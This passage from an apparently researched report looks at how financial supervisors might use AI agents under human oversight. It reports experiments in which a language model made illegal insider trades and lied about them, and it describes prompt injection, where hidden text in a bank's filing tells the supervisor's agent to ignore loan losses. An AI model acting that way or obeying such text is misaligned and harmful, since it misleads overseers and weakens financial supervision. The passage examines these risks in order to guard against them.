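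The two positions are partly compatible. The centre wants agents that can monitor, test, simulate and respond, and supervisors can keep the final say while an agent does the first three. The positions conflict over responding at machine speed, because waiting for a person to approve each response slows it down. Global News describes the agents the centre wants as able to act without human oversight. The centre's own wording is vaguer, since "respond" could mean anything from alerting a supervisor to freezing a bank's payments.

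IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, has a useful way of sorting these cases. Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services* sets out its four levels of human involvement:

- **Human-in-control:** the AI only makes recommendations, which a person is free to ignore.
- **Human-in-the-loop:** the AI acts only if a person approves.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** the AI acts unless a person stops it.
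- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the AI acts without any human involvement.

IOSCO meant these levels for judging firms' AI, but an authority could apply them to its own:

| Task | Example | Reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | An agent reads every bank's returns and raises alerts | The agent runs by itself, and staff check its alerts and a random sample of the banks it passed |
| Testing | An agent poses as thousands of customers to look for unfair answers from a bank's chatbot | Staff approve the plan and set limits, then the agent runs the tests |
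| Recommending | An agent gathers evidence and drafts the case for an inspection | A supervisor checks the evidence and decides |
| Acting | An agent stops a bank from taking new deposits | A person approves each action |

Some actions are harmless enough to automate, such as reminding a bank that its return is late. VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* gives six questions for telling such tasks apart from riskier ones: whether the AI has enough data, whether the rules are fixed, whether the AI's objectives are clear, whether the authority makes the decision alone, whether someone can be held responsible for mistakes, and how serious those mistakes would be.

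Sending reminders passes easily on all six questions, while deciding whether to rescue a failing bank does badly on nearly all of them. There are few past cases to learn from, and governments often change the rules during a crisis. The aims conflict, since protecting depositors may cost taxpayers money. The finance ministry will usually be involved, and a mistake could start a panic. Applying the six questions therefore gives much the same result as the World Bank's principle, with people in charge of the decisions that matter most.

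The hardest case is a crisis facility through which a central bank automatically starts lending when a particular measure of market stress crosses a line set in advance. Officials would control the rule but not each use of it. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider overall accountability more important than having a person in the loop. By that standard, an automatic facility could be acceptable if a named official answers for how it works. It would still not fit the World Bank's principle easily, but it would fit much better than an agent that chose which banks to support, because officials could explain and debate a fixed rule beforehand.

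This division of work could also break down gradually. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to take over higher-level tasks unnoticed, even at cautious authorities, because it saves money and performs well on specific tasks. If supervisors approve every recommendation an agent makes, the agent is in practice making the decisions. An authority can check for this by occasionally inserting a recommendation it knows is wrong and seeing whether anyone objects.

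### How AI supervision can go wrong

The Cambridge survey's list of risks includes "loss of human oversight and collective forgetting", in which an organisation automates a task and then forgets how to do it by hand. In the survey, 55% of firms and 42% of authorities ranked it among the main risks of AI in finance. The survey's researchers cite this risk when they argue for agents at authorities, but authorities could face it too. Supervisors who have spent years approving an agent's work may struggle to assess a bank themselves if the agent fails during a crisis.

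An agent is also most likely to be wrong in a crisis. NDTV Profit's *Central Banks Using AI For Low-Risk Processes, Wary Of Cybersecurity* describes the think tank OMFIF's discussions with ten central banks, most of which were trying AI only on low-risk work such as scanning market news. Reliability was a leading worry because AI tools often misread unusual situations, which central banks exist partly to handle.

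Firms may learn to satisfy a supervisor's AI model instead of fixing the problems it is meant to detect. Suppose an authority uses an agent to rate banks' compliance reports, and a bank learns that reports score higher if they mention regular staff training. The bank can add a paragraph about training without training anyone. If it can guess which commercial model the authority uses, it can privately test drafts on that model until one scores well. Surprise inspections would help, because examiners would see files that the bank had no chance to rewrite for them.

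A dishonest firm could go further and attack the agent. One method is prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that the AI will read. A document might contain text, invisible to people, that tells the agent to ignore the bank's loan losses, and the agent could obey it. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, lists prompt injection among several ways to manipulate AI, along with corrupting its training data, and notes that no comprehensive defence exists. He also describes a "defender's dilemma", in which an attacker needs to find only one weakness while the defender has to watch for all of them.

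Such an attack is more dangerous against an agent than against a summarising tool, because an agent that can open other banks' files and send emails could leak confidential information, whereas a summarising tool can at worst produce a bad summary. Supervisors can reduce the danger by giving each agent access only to the files it needs and blocking it from sending anything outside the authority. But restricting its access to files would also make it less useful for comparing banks, which is one of the best reasons to have it.

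Confidentiality affects the choice of supplier as well. World Commerce Review argues that authorities have good reason to be reluctant to use commercial systems, especially those from foreign vendors. In the Cambridge survey, authorities were less worried about their own use of AI than about firms' use of it. The objective they most often expected their own use to make harder to achieve was technology and cyber resilience, cited by 10 of 74 authorities (14%).

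If a supervisor and a bank use the same AI model, they may miss the same problems. Suppose the bank's AI misses 10% of suspicious payments, and the supervisor's AI, checking the same payments, also misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If both use the same model and make identical mistakes, 10% get past both, and the supervisor's check catches nothing the bank's AI missed.

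OpenAI's models were the most widely used among both firms and authorities in the Cambridge survey, so the overlap in suppliers is already large. Organisations that share a supplier may still make different mistakes, because they give the model different data and instructions. But an authority that wants an independent check has good reason to use a different model from the firms it supervises, or to combine AI with simple rules and have people review a sample of cases.

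An agent may also break rules by itself. The Systemic Risk Centre cites experiments published in 2024 in which a language model, told to comply with securities laws, carried out illegal insider trades and lied about them. This gives supervisors good reason both to test banks' agents thoroughly and to keep separate records of their own agents' actions rather than trust the agents' accounts.

### Trials by authorities

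Few authorities have tried agents in supervision. S&P Global's *Closing the gap* reports that those few have kept to low-risk uses. The most relevant projects come from the Bank for International Settlements, and most keep people in charge.

BIS's *Project AISE* describes a virtual assistant that the bank's innovation centre in Toronto is developing for supervisors of retail payments. The project compares several designs under identical conditions, including conventional analysis with fixed rules and language models that work within tight limits. This should show whether the more complicated designs are useful enough to justify their complexity, which vendors have little reason to test. The designs emphasise evidence for every output, structured human review and models that an authority can run on its own computers. In April 2026 the project was still a proof of concept that used only synthetic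 data, so it can't yet show how well the assistant would work on real banks.

According to BIS's *Project Noor*, the project's prototype for checking firms' models would include tools that show which factors influenced a decision and how sensitive the decision is to changes in them. A supervisor might learn, for example, that a bank's model refused a mortgage to someone earning £30,000 but would have approved it at £32,000. The supervisor could then check whether the model treats similar customers alike. Banks remain responsible for explaining their own models, and Noor doesn't set a standard they must meet.

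Noor would give supervisors an independent way to check what a bank tells them, without handing any decision to an agent. Its explanations could still mislead, as with other explainability methods. Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project* reports that supervisors need enough technical knowledge to challenge firms' models but are not expected to be able to build advanced AI themselves. The Cambridge centre's April 2026 report gives no test results for Noor.

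The clearest result from 2026 comes from a tool that ranks possible problems in documents and takes no action. Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil (2026), in *Supervisory screening with large language models*, used language models to compare the prospectuses for banks' Additional Tier 1 bonds with the capital rules. These bonds are meant to absorb losses when a bank gets into serious trouble. If the wording of a prospectus departs from the rules, investors may later dispute whether they have to bear those losses.

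The researchers tested the method on anonymised documents from Credit Suisse and India's Yes Bank, where such disputes had arisen. The method found differences between the rules and the prospectuses that later mattered in those disputes. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew that both banks' documents had led to disputes. As with CONSOB's tool for green bonds, the method's value in daily work depends on how often it misses problems or raises false alarms. Supervisors would still have to read each flagged passage and decide whether it was a drafting quirk or a way for investors to avoid losses.
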